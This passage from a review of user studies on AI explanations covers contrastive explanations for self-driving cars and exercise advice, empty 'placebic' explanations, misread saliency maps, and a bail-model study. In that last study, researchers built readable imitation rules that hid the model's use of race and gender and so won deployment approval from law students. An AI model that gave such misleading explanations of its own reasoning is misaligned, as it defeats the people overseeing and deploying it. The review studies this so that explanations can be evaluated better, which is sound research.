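People rated "Why" explanations highest but learned the most from "Why Not" explanations. The difference in ratings between the two was barely significant. On the quiz as a whole, the "Why Not" group did significantly better than the "What" and "What If" groups. It also did better than the "Why" group at predicting the car's actions and identifying who had broken a rule, but not at choosing the best description of a scene.

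The contrast may explain only part of the advantage. For collisions and near misses, Omeiza's template for "Why Not" explanations emphatically stated the traffic rule, while the "Why" template mentioned only how someone had broken it. Reading the rule first should make a violation easier to spot. But for emergencies, such as giving way to an ambulance, the two templates called for the same information, and the "Why Not" group still did significantly better. This result is the study's best evidence that the contrast itself helped. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, likewise reports that the type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions.

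The change in people's trust had almost no correlation with their understanding, as measured by quiz scores (0.04), and ratings of most aspects of trust fell after people saw the scenarios. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people who understand from an explanation why a car crashed can reasonably trust it less. Some of the scenarios ended in a crash, and one participant commented that a self-driving car ought to avoid collisions more often.

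The scenarios were only pictures, and Omeiza wrote the explanations by hand. Passengers in a real car would have less time to read the explanations and more reason to care about them.

### Learning from a contrast without deciding better

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), the foil was the answer a person would probably give. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's choices. Each explanation compared the AI's recommendation with the answer the second model predicted.

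Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for instance, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favor of pilates, including its intensity and indoor setting. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for flexibility.

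Buçinca and colleagues analyzed data from 628 people. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without the AI, depending on their group, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right in 71.4% of the tasks. The scores in the table are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Group | Correct afterward, working alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
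|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. The gap was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The advantage over a random foil was smaller and not significant (p = 0.09), so a well-chosen foil may matter less than having any comparison. Even a random exercise usually suited the person in some way, as Buçinca and colleagues point out, but a random treatment in medicine would often be an absurd foil.

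Using the person's own answer as the foil didn't produce significantly more learning than an ordinary explanation, even though this foil doesn't have to be predicted. People also disliked it. They felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast before answering, perhaps because the AI was criticizing a choice they had already made.

Learning more did not make people better at the task while they had the AI's help. They got 56% right with predicted contrasts and 58% with ordinary explanations, a difference that wasn't significant. The AI alone would have got 71%. When the AI was wrong, people with its support were right 14% of the time, and people without it 29%. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, and those reasons can be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong.

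The study's design gave people little chance to do better when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the foil was always wrong too, and usually worse, so people were comparing two bad exercises. We don't know whether they would have caught more mistakes if the foil had sometimes been correct.

People also could not tell how much they were learning, as how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they improved. Those who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were slightly more accurate but also followed more bad advice. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could easily pick a kind that taught people less.

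The experiment covered a single task, and it tested people immediately afterward, so the improvement may not last. People who scored high on open-minded thinking benefited more from the predicted contrasts than people who scored low (52% against 42% correct afterward). The researchers removed people who scored below 20% with the AI but didn't apply this rule to the group without the AI. That may exaggerate the gains over having no AI, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between types of explanation.

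### Reasons without content

In the classic experiment on generic reasons, Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library copier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if they heard "because I have to make copies". The last reason is entirely generic, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. When the researcher had 20 pages to copy, the generic reason no longer helped.

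Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on an app that recommends meals. ("Placebic" means that an explanation looks like a reason but has no content.) The 30 participants, all with a background in IT, planned a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." For lunch, the app recommended a salad. These are the numbers of people in each group who agreed with two statements or followed that recommendation:

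| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations increased trust almost as much as real ones, and slightly more people felt they understood the app with the empty explanations than with the real ones. The empty explanations contained nothing to understand, so this feeling did not reflect actual understanding.

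Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests because the groups were small. The difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one (2 against 9) would rarely happen by chance, but the difference in salads (0 against 4) would happen nearly one time in ten. The app was also a mock-up, and little was at stake in choosing a lunch. People might look more closely at the reasons given for refusing them a loan, just as people at the copier were harder to persuade when the request was larger.

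Other experiments have found that poor explanations reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations of varying quality. People significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw explanations that sounded plausible but weren't faithful to the AI were less likely to follow it than those who saw no explanation.

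The difference may depend on whether a reader can disagree with the explanation. Nobody can dispute that their details are "necessary for the algorithm", but a definite claim about a song or a picture can clash with what a person already thinks. If so, a bank that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to prefer the credit-profile letter, because a more specific one would give the applicant something to dispute.

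A system's accuracy also affects how people respond to its explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations never increased the trust people reported. They lowered it for the best classifier and made no difference for the worst, which people distrusted anyway. For the middle classifier, people's behavior showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random. So readers seemed to notice the quality of an explanation mainly when the system was neither obviously good nor obviously bad.

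*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests of what they had learned after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. It also describes an experiment in which empty explanations increased trust only if people thought the explanations came from a human.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Shymanski and colleagues point out that people are more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none, and the extra comparison would help with this problem. If a contrastive explanation only matched an empty one, its improvement over no explanation would come from giving any explanation at all rather than from the contrast.

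How specific an explanation is can also affect whether people want to step in. In a simulator study with 39 passengers, Omeiza varied how specific a self-driving car's explanations were and how often the car misperceived the road. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that vague and specific explanations made passengers feel about equally safe and calm, but affected their wish to take over the driving differently. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) reports that passengers felt less safe and more anxious as the car made more errors. That anxiety is useful if it leads a passenger to take over from a car that is misperceiving the road.

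### Misreading highlights

An explanation can be ambiguous even when it consists of exact numbers. A heat map over text colors each word according to its score, and readers have to judge each word's importance from its color. Schuff and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that a word's length affects this judgment, although it has nothing to do with the score. Jacovi and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the words on either side affect it too.

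Suppose a heat map over our applicant's file gives "rent" and "unemployment" the same score. Readers might still think one mattered more because of its length. If "recent" appears next to "default" and only "default" has a high score, they might take the whole phrase as the reason. A test that compares only the scores would not detect either misreading. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts reduced some of the distortion, so part of the ambiguity comes from the format rather than the attribution.

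Readers of image explanations must also judge whether the highlighted evidence supports the prediction. *HIVE* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four types of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led participants to trust even incorrect predictions, and participants had difficulty using them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This second task is like a test of target discriminativeness in which a person replaces the classifier. A program may be able to distinguish two maps that look equally convincing to a person.

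Researchers can detect misplaced trust only if the system they study makes many mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged four correct and four incorrect answers to problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, so the researchers could separate trust in correct answers from trust in incorrect ones.

### A clear explanation of an untrustworthy model

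Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to mislead people with explanations that were easy to read and almost always agreed with the model. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to consider earlier jail time and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

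Next they produced three sets of if-then rules that imitated the model. They chose the rules with a method that favored low overlap and high cover, which BETA also uses to measure unambiguity. Of the 47 students, 41 each saw either the model's own rules or one of the three imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
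|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four rule sets were readable, so readability alone can't have raised trust. Trust depended on whether the rules mentioned race and gender, and the students' written comments confirm this. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

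An imitation of a model can agree with it and still give the wrong reasons, because facts about people are correlated. For example, the bank's letters attribute refusals to low income when the refusals depend only on postal codes. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it agrees with the model in every case.

The students had read a warning that the rules showed only correlations, not causes, but it did little to help them. They reasoned sensibly from what they saw, yet most would have deployed a model that they would probably have rejected had they seen its actual rules. Understanding every rule they were shown might not have prevented this mistake.

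The remaining six students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that this solves the problem. These six had also taken part in the survey about which facts the model should ignore, so unlike most applicants, they already had a good idea of what to look for.
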